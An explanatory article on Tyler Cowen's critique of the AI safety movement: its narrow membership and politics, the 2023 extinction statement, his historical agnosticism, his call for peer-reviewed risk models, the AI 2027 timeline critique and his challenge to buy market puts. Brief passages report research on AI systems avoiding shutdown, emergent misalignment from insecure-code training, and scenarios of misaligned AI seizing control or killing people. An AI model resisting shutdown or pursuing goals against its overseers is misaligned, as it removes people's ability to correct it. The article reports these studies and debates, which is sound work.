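# Tyler Cowen's critique of the AI safety movement as a community

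## The AI safety movement and Cowen's account of its members and politics

Tyler Cowen is an American economist and a professor at George Mason University in Virginia. He writes the blog Marginal Revolution with his colleague Alex Tabarrok, hosts an interview podcast, and runs Emergent Ventures, a grant programme for talented young people. In 2023 he was a columnist for Bloomberg Opinion, and he now writes for The Free Press. The Economist's *Tyler Cowen, the man who wants to know everything* (2025) describes him as Silicon Valley's favourite economist.

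Since 2022 Cowen has argued that the AI safety movement is a narrow community and that this narrowness hurts its cause. The movement consists of researchers, writers, donors and campaigners who treat catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a leading problem. Many of them worry most about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of human prospects. Much of their technical work concerns alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers and users intend.

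The movement grew out of several overlapping circles. The rationalists started on a few blogs in the 2000s, beginning with Overcoming Bias, according to The New Atlantis' *Rational Magic*. They later gathered on the forum LessWrong and in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others developed many of the arguments about AI risk. Members of effective altruism (EA) use evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Some concluded that a threat to everyone who might ever live deserved a large share of both. Transformer's 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies* recounts that EA then steered a lot of talent and money into early AI safety research.

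Company founders read the same arguments, and Transformer's article credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* with partly motivating the founding of OpenAI. Rationalists and tech figures still gather regularly at Lighthaven, a former hotel in downtown Berkeley, according to the New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley’s Techno-Religion* (2025).

Because the groups overlap, Cowen often switches between discussing them. Some of his remarks are about effective altruists, some about rationalists, and some about the executives and engineers who signed a public warning in 2023. A remark about one group does not always apply to the others.

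### Talent and influence

Cowen usually begins with praise. In a talk on effective altruism (EA) at the University of St Andrews in December 2022, he called the movement strongly positive on balance, partly because it attracted far more talented young people than anything else he knew of. He had seen this at Emergent Ventures, where the smartest applicants kept turning out to have connections to EA, and he considered it the most important fact about the movement. His other reason was that he thinks so poorly of traditional charity that he gives credit to any group that pushes donors to do better.

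A few months earlier, Cowen had asked the philosopher William MacAskill, a leader of the effective altruism movement, why such people join, and had ruled out the answer that the movement is simply correct. In Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022), MacAskill suggested that the movement had found an untapped market of altruistic people. He said that altruism is like a luxury good, and that people with secure careers can afford more of it. He added that problems that are both intellectually interesting and practically important may appeal to "the nerds of the world". This explanation is friendly to the movement, but it also describes a small pool of potential recruits.

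In an April 2023 post on Marginal Revolution, *EA, AI, and the rationality community*, Cowen extended the praise to the whole movement. He quoted a LessWrong commenter who said that alignment ideas, EA and the rationalists had played a substantial role in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The commenter would have felt better about a world without those companies, but Cowen called the influence "truly remarkable" and wrote that people should respect it whether or not they agreed with the ideas. He was "all for" funding AI safety, and he has funded alignment work himself. He added a point that many advocates would dislike, which is that there would be no real interest in safety without progress in AI.

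Hartree's sympathetic summary of the St Andrews talk, *Tyler on effective altruism (December 2022)*, reports that Cowen praised small extremist communities in the question session. He called them a source of great value, provided they are extreme in the right respects and do not grow too big. He therefore does not treat small size as a fault in itself, and his complaint about narrowness is mostly about politics, since a small, odd group may produce excellent ideas and still be badly placed to get a law through Congress.

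### Demographics is destiny

At St Andrews, Cowen offered a general rule about social movements: "demographics is destiny". He does not think anyone can fully separate a movement's philosophy from the people who hold it, and he believes that over time the members' social group shapes the movement more than its founding arguments do. On this view, people who want to know where a movement is heading should look at who joins it and be ready for what Cowen called the "stupider version" of the theory.

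Cowen modeled his account on libertarianism, a movement he knows well. In the 1970s it had a tight logical structure and a sophisticated exponent in the philosopher Robert Nozick. Cowen described its actual members as largely nerdy white men, along with rural, gun-owning, anti-authoritarian white men who had their own grudges. The United States ended up with whatever those groups turned into, not with Nozick's libertarianism.

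He then applied the rule to EA. The American members he had met were young, very clever, coastal and highly educated, and they had a social conscience. Cowen thought this described the Democratic Party, and he expected EA to evolve into a branch of it that would make philanthropy somewhat more global and more effective. He thought existential risk, the "funny, weird thing" among EA's concerns, would fit badly within the party. He admitted that his experience of the movement was limited and that it might be different in other countries.

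As evidence, Cowen said he had recently advised an EA audience to become more religious, to learn from the Mormons, and in many cases to become social conservatives, by which he meant a voluntary way of living and not a programme for government. The audience was shocked. Cowen did not mind that people disagreed, but he was struck that they seemed never to have heard the suggestion before. Afterwards a woman whispered to him that she was a social conservative and an effective altruist, and asked him not to tell anyone.

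The story is a single anecdote, but MacAskill had already conceded the main fact behind it. In the July 2022 interview, Cowen asked whether EA would escape Conquest's Second Law, the saying that institutions not explicitly designed to be right-wing end up left-wing, and cited the Rockefeller, Ford and Pew foundations as examples. MacAskill answered that effective altruists did tend to be very socially liberal and economically moderate, although nobody had selected them for it. He expected inertia to keep them roughly there, and asked what mechanism had caused the foundations to drift. Cowen's answer, in the St Andrews talk, is the constituency.

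Effective altruists who responded to the talk online were not all persuaded. One argued that people's political values change after childhood and that education tends to liberalise them, so a socially liberal movement can keep recruiting from conservative families. The same reader distrusted demographic forecasts because forecasters can keep postponing the predicted majority to a later election. Another took Cowen to mean that social conservatives could accept EA's principles if nobody presented them as a left-wing cause, which would make the drift avoidable. A third objected that a drift over decades hardly matters to the many people in AI safety who soon expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people can.

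That last reply works only if timelines are short. It also doesn't address the near-term problem, because a movement that wants legislation within a few years has to work with the members it already has.

### The Bay Area and the comparison with religion

Cowen commented on the rationalists as a subculture before the current argument over AI. In *Excerpt from my chat with Ezra*, Cowen (2017) told the journalist Ezra Klein that he read and enjoyed their work but would approve of them more if they called themselves "the irrationality community". He considered rationalism "just another kind of religion", with its own ethos. He said there was nothing wrong with that, but he objected to the idea that theirs was the one objective vantage point. He thought it was an extremely culturally specific way of seeing the world, which is something he said travel teaches people to notice.

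The writer Julia Galef, in *Contra Tyler, on "Is rationality a religion?"*, replied that everyone is overconfident and assumes their own ethos is correct, but that rationalists at least solicit criticism and state their premises openly, which most people almost never do. Bryan Caplan, an economist at Cowen's own university, went further and wrote that the community's fundamentals do provide the one true, objective vantage point, which was exactly the attitude Cowen had complained about. But Caplan also thought rationalists were too credulous about what he called "sci-fi" scenarios, including hostile AI. Other rationalists accepted part of the criticism, and at least one thought that concentrating the community in the Bay Area had been a mistake, because people who live in one place come to share its assumptions.

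Cowen said something similar about the region in 2024, in *Tyler Cowen*, a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel at a conference on economic and scientific progress. He called people in the Bay Area the smartest he had ever met, on average, and said that they "overvalue intelligence" as a result. He also said they came close to "thinking in terms of infinities" about both creation and destruction, whereas people in Washington think at the margin. He found Washington much wiser on the whole, but added that a country full of people like those in Washington would stop growing. His remarks cover technologists who expect an AI boom as much as those who expect a disaster. He was blunter about EA, saying he had noticed "some cult-like tendencies" and an uneasy mix of secular and semi-religious elements.

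The comparison with religion has since become common, and it is no longer applied only to the safety side. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), the philosopher Émile P. Torres places the doomers in the same futuristic faith as the accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. If Torres is right, the comparison gives no reason to believe one group over the other. Cowen, who had urged effective altruists to be more religious, does not quite mean the comparison as an insult. He argues that they should recognise their outlook as one tradition among several.

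### The one-sentence warning

In a one-sentence statement published at the end of May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, urged the world to make the risk of extinction from AI a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many executives and engineers at leading AI companies signed the statement.

In his June 2023 column *What the AI 'extinction' warning gets wrong*, Cowen called the list of signers impressive and said they seemed sincere, but predicted that the statement would produce more backlash than assent. He looked at the list as a congressional chief of staff might. The best-known names came from the West Coast, especially California and Seattle. There was a cluster from Toronto and a few from Britain, but hardly anyone from the Midwest or the South. He asked where the community bankers and car dealership owners were. Members of Congress answer to their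 districts, few of which had anyone on the list.

He later explained the comparison with bankers to Patel. Community banks operate in many American counties and have connections to every member of the House of Representatives. The technology industry is mostly in one region where one party dominates, so it has far less political influence than its size suggests. The same reasoning applies to the safety movement, which draws on the same region.

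Cowen also complained in the column that the statement came with no white paper or policy recommendations, and he suspected that the signers could not agree on anything more. Scientists who saw an asteroid approaching, he argued, would surely have specific proposals for deflecting it. Many signers were also building the technology they warned about, on the grounds that someone less responsible would take their place if they stopped. Cowen thought this reason was perfectly legitimate but did not expect the public to accept it. He also thought the comparison with pandemics was a poor choice, since the United States remained unprepared for the next one after more than a million deaths in the last one.

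Cowen did not see the AI safety movement as "a left-wing political project", though he thought a reader who knew only the statement might conclude that it was. This is in slight tension with the St Andrews forecast six months earlier, but the two are compatible if the talk was about where EA would end up and the column was about what the wider safety movement was at the time.

Cowen's criticism that the statement lacks proposals is fair, but it is too broad if applied to the whole movement, because an open letter in March 2023 had asked for a pause in AI development. A short statement can also attract people who wouldn't sign a detailed one, and Cowen granted that the brevity might be a bold move.

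### From extinction to national security

The column's main argument concerned the word "extinction" itself. Cowen had sketched the argument in April on Marginal Revolution, where he called the "Doomsters" the greatest accelerationists in practice. Put together, the two pieces give this chain of reasoning:

1. In politics, some groups "own" some issues. American voters trust Democrats more on Social Security, so any mention of the subject helps Democrats, even when a Republican has a good point to make.
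2. The national security establishment owns existential risk and foreign threats in the same way.
3. Talk of extinction therefore moves AI into that establishment's territory, and officials at ordinary regulatory agencies lose their say.
4. National security officials give priority to defeating foreign adversaries. They doubt that anyone would monitor or punish China or Russia under an international agreement to limit AI, so they will not rely on one.
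5. The more powerful people say AI will be, the more these officials will insist on American superiority, and that is a reason to speed up research.

Cowen likes where this leads. At St Andrews he had said he could see the case for stopping AI if someone had a magic wand to do it. Since no one does, he saw the practical question as whether the United States or China would get there first, and he wanted the United States to win. He was still arguing along these lines in March 2026, when The Free Press' *Tyler Cowen* page listed his column *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, with a summary warning that America's enemies will not slow down. The argument is aimed at people who want AI to slow down. Cowen suggested that they might serve their own goals better by working on mundane matters such as copyright and libel.

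The argument depends most on step 3, which is also the hardest step to prove. Defence officials have reasons to want advanced AI regardless of the language people use about it, including its military uses and the rivalry with China. They might well have taken charge even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

Still, Gary Marcus, a long-standing sceptic of the claims made for language models, has come to a similar view from a different starting point. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he suggests that hype was perhaps part of the reason Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dealt so aggressively with AI companies. He argues that doomers helped persuade the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. Marcus hedges, and he describes a plausible influence without pointing to documents that show it.

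Safety advocates had long feared that their warnings could speed AI up, and Cowen agrees that warnings can do so. According to Transformer, the field's early members avoided publicity because they thought it might set off a race towards superintelligence. The effect of Bostrom's book on the founding of OpenAI suggests they had reason to worry. They talked mainly to researchers, executives and policymakers instead, which left them with very few allies elsewhere.

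### How narrow the base was by 2026

People inside the movement now make many of Cowen's criticisms themselves. Transformer cites a survey from about 2024 in which 17 prominent AI safety experts named the community's big mistakes. Their main complaints were overly theoretical argument and "being too insular". One respondent, Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thought the field had put too much into fundraising and back-room deals at the expense of its public image. Another, the researcher Daniel Filan, said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect something had gone wrong.

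In March 2026, a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office against the AI race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white.

Some supporters from outside the original circles want to change this. John Sherman, a video producer from Baltimore who knew nothing about AI until a few years ago, told Transformer that the movement needs ordinary people who will talk to their own communities, instead of "strangers from a foreign land". Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will legislate on AI and that organised constituencies will decide what is in the law. Cowen makes nearly the same point about the community bankers.

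Others think the narrowness was a reasonable choice. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Dial of Progress* called mass movements "dumb" and hard to aim, said the problem probably needs very specific solutions, and feared that polarisation would make sane discussion harder. The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer that a popular movement might drop existential risk while trying to please everyone. He considers expert credibility one of the AI safety movement's best assets and does not want to waste it.

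Leicht has a point about the experts. Belief in the danger reaches well beyond Berkeley, so Cowen's picture of a regional subculture needs correcting. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. But support from conference researchers, unlike support from car dealers, does not give the movement a presence in the districts that Cowen had in mind.

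Opinion polls show a large potential constituency for restraining AI, but mostly for reasons other than the movement's. In an NBC News poll that Transformer reports, AI had a worse net rating among voters than ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. A 2025 poll by Seismic found women more than twice as concerned about AI as men, although women are scarce in the safety field. In the same poll, existential risk ranked last among worries about AI in every demographic group.

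Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, has tried to join the two. In December 2025 he called for a moratorium on new data centres. The Spectator's *Inside the Democrats’ AI skepticism* (2026) reports that he gave democratic and economic reasons, arguing that the wealthiest should not monopolise the benefits of AI. In February 2026 he met Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run the movement's best-known pessimist institute, at their Berkeley offices. A few weeks later he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez released a moratorium bill that promised "to ensure the safety of humanity". Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* observes that this populist moment is not quite what traditional AI safety people had hoped for. Some critics of the industry were unhappy too, complaining on the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 that Sanders mentioned data centres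 and labour only in passing and gave most of his attention to "doomerism".

The movement's opponents have adopted the conclusion that Cowen feared a casual reader might draw. Tyler Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes a wave of online accounts accusing people who warn about AI of promoting "left-wing or globalist agendas". Johnston attributes much of the campaign to industry insiders and political groups, but agrees that well-funded safety groups also deserve scrutiny.

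This only partly bears out Cowen's December 2022 forecast. The movement has found its most prominent political ally on the left, as he would have expected, but it has not dissolved into the Democratic Party. A former Biden official quoted by Transformer said that people on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil". Of the movement's ideas, Sanders took up existential risk, which Cowen had expected to fit poorly.

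## Cowen's objections from history and from the lack of peer-reviewed models

Cowen also criticises members of the AI safety movement for relying on long abstract arguments instead of looking at history, and for writing for their own forums instead of sending formal models to scientific journals. He published both criticisms within a few weeks in the spring of 2023.

### The March 2023 essay

In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), Cowen wrote that most living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", in which America dominated much of the world and no truly radical technology arrived. He expected AI to end this period and thought hardly anyone was ready.

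Cowen starts with historical precedent. When the printing press was new, nobody had any real idea what it would bring, and nobody foresaw the effects of fossil fuels. The press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Cowen would still choose to have it "in a heartbeat". He concluded that people can imperfectly predict the short-term effects of a radical technology, but that no one is good at predicting its later effects.

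From this he derived what he called "radical agnosticism", the view that all specific scenarios about AI are pretty unlikely. He considered extinction a distant possibility, like every other specific future. He therefore declined to debate pessimists on their own terms.

Cowen then argued that because destroying is easier than creating, someone who imagines the future from a blank slate can easily describe how it all ends ("boom!") but will struggle to describe how everything holds together. The longer people talk about the future in this way, he claimed, the more pessimistic they become. He was distressed by accounts of people "arguing" themselves into worrying about AI risk, especially with nine-part arguments built on concepts from old LessWrong posts. If he is right, a community that discusses AI risk for years will drift towards pessimism whether or not the danger is real.

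Cowen's advice that "we should take the plunge" also depended on the premise that the old stability is ending anyway. Since nobody can choose to keep things as they are, he argued, Americans may as well get some benefit from the disruption. He saw no reason to wait until China built the technology.

### Alexander's reply and Cowen's answer

Scott Alexander replied within days on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander asked readers to imagine that astronomers had spotted a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would know what was going to happen or find that uncertainty reassuring.

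Alexander then considered whether Cowen meant that new inventions almost never kill humanity. None of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture has done so, which gives a base rate of 0%. But Alexander could also count the dozen or so times that a more intelligent species succeeded an earlier human one. The older species died out each time, which gives a base rate of about 100%. Anyone relying on one of these rates has to explain why it is the right one, and Cowen had not.

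Cowen may instead have meant that extinction is one of a hundred possibilities and so has about a 1% chance. Alexander replied that anyone can lower that figure by inventing more scenarios. In his example of an alien ship, the aliens might be missionaries or want to buy uranium, but listing these possibilities does not make the ship less dangerous. He put his own estimate of extinction from AI at 33% and asked for Cowen's.

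Alexander was less convincing when he said that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. A person might be equally ignorant about whether AI will kill everyone, enrich everyone or change very little, but these outcomes exclude one another, so they cannot each have a 50% chance. The probability depends on how one divides up the possibilities, as it did with the aliens.

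Cowen called Alexander's post "a gross misrepresentation" in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023). He said Alexander had ignored his points that AI is coming anyway, that China matters, and that nobody can do much more for safety until they have seen more of the technology. Alexander had also left out Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that no single mind can gather the knowledge scattered through a society, and Knightian uncertainty, to which nobody can assign a probability. Cowen told rationalists and effective altruists to "radically expand the kinds of arguments they are able to process". He also asked where the clergy, politicians and historians were among the signers of that month's pause letter.

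He also gave an example of the historical reasoning he wanted. Yudkowsky had just argued that governments should be willing to bomb rogue data centres. Cowen thought anyone with a sense of history would distrust a call for violence based on an abstract argument that few people accept, and would recheck the premises.

Alexander responded again, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270*, the two were partly arguing about whether he had misunderstood the essay. Cowen has a good case that he did. Alexander's summary jumps from uncertainty to "it'll be fine", while Cowen's advice to take the plunge also depends on his claims about China and the end of stability. But those claims are about what to do and don't support his estimate of the risk. Knightian uncertainty doesn't support it either, because if nobody can attach a probability to extinction, Cowen cannot call it a distant possibility.

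### Mowshowitz's reply

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agreed with much more of the essay. He thought the printing press and nearly every other invention had been good, and he was happy with GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. He didn't believe anyone could prevent its successor. He disagreed with Cowen about AI smarter than people, because such a system would make its own decisions, whereas earlier tools only helped people do what they wanted.

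Mowshowitz argued that once AI systems control the future, most possible outcomes are bad for humans, and a good one requires several particular things to go right. On this view survival is unlikely, so Cowen's agnosticism should make people more worried. The argument assumes that AI systems will take control and will have goals that people do not share, and these assumptions need their own support.

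Mowshowitz also questioned the history. He argued that someone who watched the first humans use fire could have guessed that they would come to dominate the Earth, and that in the myth of Prometheus the gods withhold fire from humans for much that reason. He did not recognise the description of pessimists as people who talk themselves into their view, and he could not recall anyone relying on the idea that destroying is easier than creating. If the race with China really left no choice, he wanted people to admit how large a risk they were taking instead of treating an unknown risk as almost zero.

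### Which premises survive

Cowen's historical premise holds for details, since nobody in 1450 could have predicted the Wars of Religion from the printing press. It is weaker for broad outcomes, and extinction is a very broad one because many different sequences of events would lead to it.

The step from "every specific scenario is unlikely" to "extinction is unlikely" has the same problem. If a hundred scenarios each have a 0.3% chance and no two can happen together, there is a 30% chance that one of them happens. People who write detailed scenarios already accept that the details are improbable. Eli Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about superhuman AI that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he said that the particular goals of the story's AI systems had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being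 right. He still thought the broad course of events was plausible.

Cowen offered no evidence that discussion makes people pessimistic, but the idea is testable, and Lifland's interview contains something close to an example. *AI 2027* has two endings. In one, a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, and in the other, people slow down and survive, with some luck. Lifland said the team tried for a while to write a good ending that depended less on luck but "had trouble writing anything that seemed realistic". Cowen had predicted this difficulty. The team concluded instead that a safe outcome really would be hard to reach, and the exercise alone cannot show who is right.

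Alexander's 33% is well above the 5–10% he gives as the median answer in a survey of AI researchers. Years of discussion among rationalists might have raised their estimates, but people who are already worried about AI are also more likely to join the community.

Cowen's premise that stability is ending has held up best, and even Mowshowitz granted it. But it doesn't settle how fast to develop AI. Mowshowitz pointed out that a person who must eventually board an aeroplane can still spend the time beforehand making aeroplanes safer.

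### The challenge to publish

In April 2023 Cowen asked GPT-4 to name the leading attempt at a canonical paper on the risk from AGI. He wanted a refereed paper in a leading science journal, with a formal model or a calibration showing that the risk was fairly high. GPT-4 replied that no single paper had that status and suggested a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Cowen wrote on Marginal Revolution that this answer was not far from "nothing, there is no such paper". He had also asked people who ought to know, and one had immediately answered "zero".

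Cowen thought the lack of peer-reviewed models was strange for people who call themselves rationalists. If the chance of catastrophe is 99%, 80% or even 30%, he argued, somebody should be able to model "the basic mechanics and interlocking pieces". He thought anyone who believed the world was at stake should be obsessed with doing so, if only to persuade everyone else. If the best journals were closed or unfair, they could post the paper and its referee reports online. He added that none of this meant the claims were wrong.

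Cowen had looked at three papers and said they were not close to counting:

- Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* breaks the argument into six premises, gives each a probability and multiplies them. This is the nearest of the three to a calibration, but the probabilities are Carlsmith's own judgements.
- *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, by Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, explains how ordinary training methods could produce systems that seek power.
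- *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, is a research agenda.

Ngo, then at OpenAI, responded in the comments, and Marginal Revolution reprinted his reply. He agreed that the alignment community had been remiss in not setting out its arguments in more formal papers. He knew of only one peer-reviewed paper that made the case for AI risk, a 2022 article in *AI Magazine*, and said his own was under review. But he doubted a formal model would clarify much. He wanted to establish power-seeking AI as a credible scientific hypothesis, and he thought most people who found it credible would want more research whether they put the risk at 10% or 90%.

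This answer works well for research funding, where the exact figure matters little, but less well for more drastic proposals. Stopping AI development by force might be justified if the chance of extinction is 90%, but it is much harder to defend at 10%, so people who want such measures need to support the higher number.

Refereed work on the subject has grown since then, though little of it is what Cowen requested. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, a paper at the 2021 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Alexander Turner and colleagues had already proved that in certain simplified environments an ideal agent will tend to keep its options open under most possible goals, which often means avoiding shutdown. The theorem gives no probability of disaster. Ngo's paper appeared at ICLR, another leading conference, in 2024. The same year the economist Charles Jones published *The AI Dilemma*,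 a formal model of existential risk, in *American Economic Review: Insights*, a respected economics journal. But Jones takes the risk as given and works out how much of it is worth accepting in return for faster growth.

The best-known science journals have published other kinds of work. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a policy paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in 2024. In 2026 *Nature* published an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, who trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. These papers make the danger more credible as a scientific hypothesis, as Ngo wanted, but neither derives a high chance of catastrophe from a model.

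### *AI 2027* and the claim of vindication

*AI 2027* looked like a step towards the modelling Cowen wanted. Alexander rewrote the story to make it more engaging, and it came with research supplements and simulation code. One supplement forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. The forecast used measurements of AI time horizons by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of the longest tasks it can complete reliably, measured by how long they take humans. Time horizons had been doubling at a fairly steady rate.

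In June 2025 titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist, criticized the forecast in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The forecasters had put a weight of roughly 40% on a curve in which each doubling of the AI's time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction *a*, then infinitely many doublings take T/*a* months in total. The forecasters set T at 4.5 and *a* at 0.1, so the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The starting horizon does not appear in the formula, so even an AI that could initially do only a nanosecond of work would reach an infinite horizon at the same time.

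The authors expected AI to eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, so they did not think an infinite horizon was absurd. But titotal found little reason to choose this curve, and it fitted the past badly once the model allowed for AI speeding up AI research. When run backwards with that allowance, the model implied that progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had estimated the gain from AI tools at 3% to 30%. A graph the team had circulated did not come from the model. To show how little the data narrowed the forecast, titotal drew six curves that arguably fitted it, with superhuman coders arriving anywhere from within a year to never.

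Cowen quoted the critique in his Marginal Revolution post *Modeling errors in AI doom circles*. He had been saying for years that talk of AI doom needed "traditional peer review and formal modeling", and he considered the episode a vindication.

Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo replied beneath titotal's critique. They admitted several mistakes and paid titotal a $500 bounty, but maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They said their forecast was "unfortunately" the best in the world and challenged others to do better. Cowen dismissed a reply from the authors as a "non-response".

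Mowshowitz drew the opposite conclusion from Cowen. "This is the peer! This is the review!" he wrote in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*. The authors had published their code, an outsider had found the errors, and the authors were fixing them. He considered traditional peer review completely broken and thought titotal was holding a forecast to the standards of physics. He preferred a flawed model to none because people have to make decisions about AI anyway.

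The comments on Mowshowitz's post support Cowen's case more than the post weakens it. One reader said that journal referees would have raised such objections before publication, and that few of the people who saw *AI 2027* would ever read the critique. One of the forecast's authors wrote that the timelines model had received about 5% as much effort as the story. The team had sent the model to reviewers of later drafts of the story, but almost none of them had looked at it, and nobody had raised titotal's criticisms. By titotal's account, the critique exists only because *AI 2027* had become too popular to ignore. Review prompted by popularity will miss most work that doesn't go viral. An independent referee assigned to check the model might well have caught the 45-month problem, since *The practical value of flawed models*, a mostly friendly reply to titotal, mentions that its author had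 already tried the code with the curve switched off because it looked suspicious.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, replaced the earlier model and moved the median date for full automation of coding back by three to five years. The group attributes more of the change to better modelling than to new evidence. About two years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. The old model had assumed, without its authors noticing, that software improvements do not get harder to find, and it also contained a bug. These errors were in the part of the model that titotal had tested by running it backwards.

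They kept the disputed curve. Lifland told AXRP that he had originally put 45% on accelerating growth and now puts 90% on it, with a wide range for how strong the acceleration is. He called the difficulty of setting the curve's shape one of the method's biggest limitations. But a badly built model can still be right about the direction and even the speed of change, and the pace has stayed fast. In the same interview, METR's latest figure was about 14 hours, up from perhaps two hours a year earlier, a doubling roughly every four months.

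The episode supports Cowen's case for independent review. It is weaker evidence about how dangerous AI is, because the failed model predicted when AI would automate coding, not the chance of catastrophe.

### Agnosticism and the demand for a model

Cowen's claim that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI is hard to reconcile with his complaint about the lack of peer-reviewed models. If he is right about the first, a peer-reviewed model that shows a 30% chance of extinction deserves no more trust than a forum post. Someone who consistently held that view would tell the modellers to stop. titotal came close to doing that, declining to offer an alternative forecast on the grounds that it would probably be shaky too.

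Cowen can avoid part of the difficulty because he worded his demand as a conditional. If people claim to know that the risk is very high, they should be able to show how they know it, and he can ask for this without believing that anyone will succeed. On this reading, the missing paper counts against confident predictions of doom but not against Ngo, who claims only that the hypothesis is credible. Economists also build models to see which assumptions produce a result, without treating the result as a forecast, and Cowen's request for the "basic mechanics" fits that use.

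But he also wrote that a good paper would make the idea more credible to him. So he thinks evidence could shift his view of the long run, and radical agnosticism is only his starting point.

Cowen is less consistent about his own predictions. In the same essay where he says no one can foresee the future, he says that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, and that societies which turn away from more intelligence might perish. He offered no formal model for either claim. The critic he praised applied the uncertainty more evenly, recommending plans that can survive being wrong about AI in any direction and advising against "actions that could blow up in your face", which could include going ahead with AI.

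## Cowen's challenge to worriers to bet against the stock market

Cowen also asks why people in the movement, if they really expect AI to bring disaster, hold no investments that would pay off when markets fall. The question tests both their sincerity and their understanding of finance.

An investor can bet on a fall in prices in two main ways. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back more cheaply, but can lose far more than the original stake if the price rises. A put option is a contract that pays its holder if a share or an index falls below a set price, the strike, before a set date. The buyer of a put can lose only its cost, the premium. Cowen usually talks about being "short the market", but he recommends buying puts.

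### The ten answers

Cowen set out the challenge in *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (Marginal Revolution, October 2024). He admired how readily effective altruists learn subjects from bed nets to asteroid risk, and said they could often outargue the experts. But he had never met one who understood finance equally well, which he found odd in people who stress probabilistic thinking.

He listed ten answers that he hears when he asks whether people have thought about being short the market. He called them "first-order wrong", meaning that a better defence might exist but that people use the quick version to dispose of the question. He mostly left readers to find the mistakes, with help from an AI model if they needed it. These are the most important answers, with what appears to be wrong with each:

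- **"Why should I have to gamble?"** Cowen answers this one himself. For someone who already expects disaster, the position is a hedge.
- **"How possibly can I cash in if the world ends very suddenly?"** This assumes that nothing happens between normal life and extinction. Cowen expects prices to fall once people recognise that doom might be coming, "not when doom finally arrives".
- **"But I don't know when the world is going to end!"** An investor can keep buying new puts with a small part of their wealth as the old ones expire.
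- **Owning Nvidia shares pays better.** An investor can own shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and hold puts as well. The profit on the shares is no protection against a crash.

Nobody had ever told Cowen that they would study finance to find a workable short, or that AI would soon be good enough to show them how. He found it especially odd that people who expect AI to be powerful enough to destroy humanity never mentioned the second possibility. He named one exception, the writer Aella, an AI pessimist who he believed was short the market "in essence".

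Cowen's claim about the worriers' financial ignorance is too sweeping. Some effective altruists work at hedge funds, and at least one well-known rationalist reported large profits from betting on the market crash at the start of the Covid pandemic. But the Covid bet also supports his case, because it paid off while the winner could still spend the money.

### The 2026 version

Cowen returned to the subject in August 2026 in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics*, a reply to the science writer Tom Chivers. Chivers's median expectation was that AI would boost the economy enormously, which would make shorting "a terrible idea". He also saw a real chance that AI would kill everyone, which would make shorting pointless.

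Cowen replied that worriers could stay invested and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts with strikes far below the market price. Such puts are cheap because they pay only if the market falls severely. He argued that many of the bad scenarios, and perhaps almost all, include periods of "great worry and catastrophe" when the holder could cash in. Worriers who turned out to be wrong could think of the premiums as a mistaken insurance policy.

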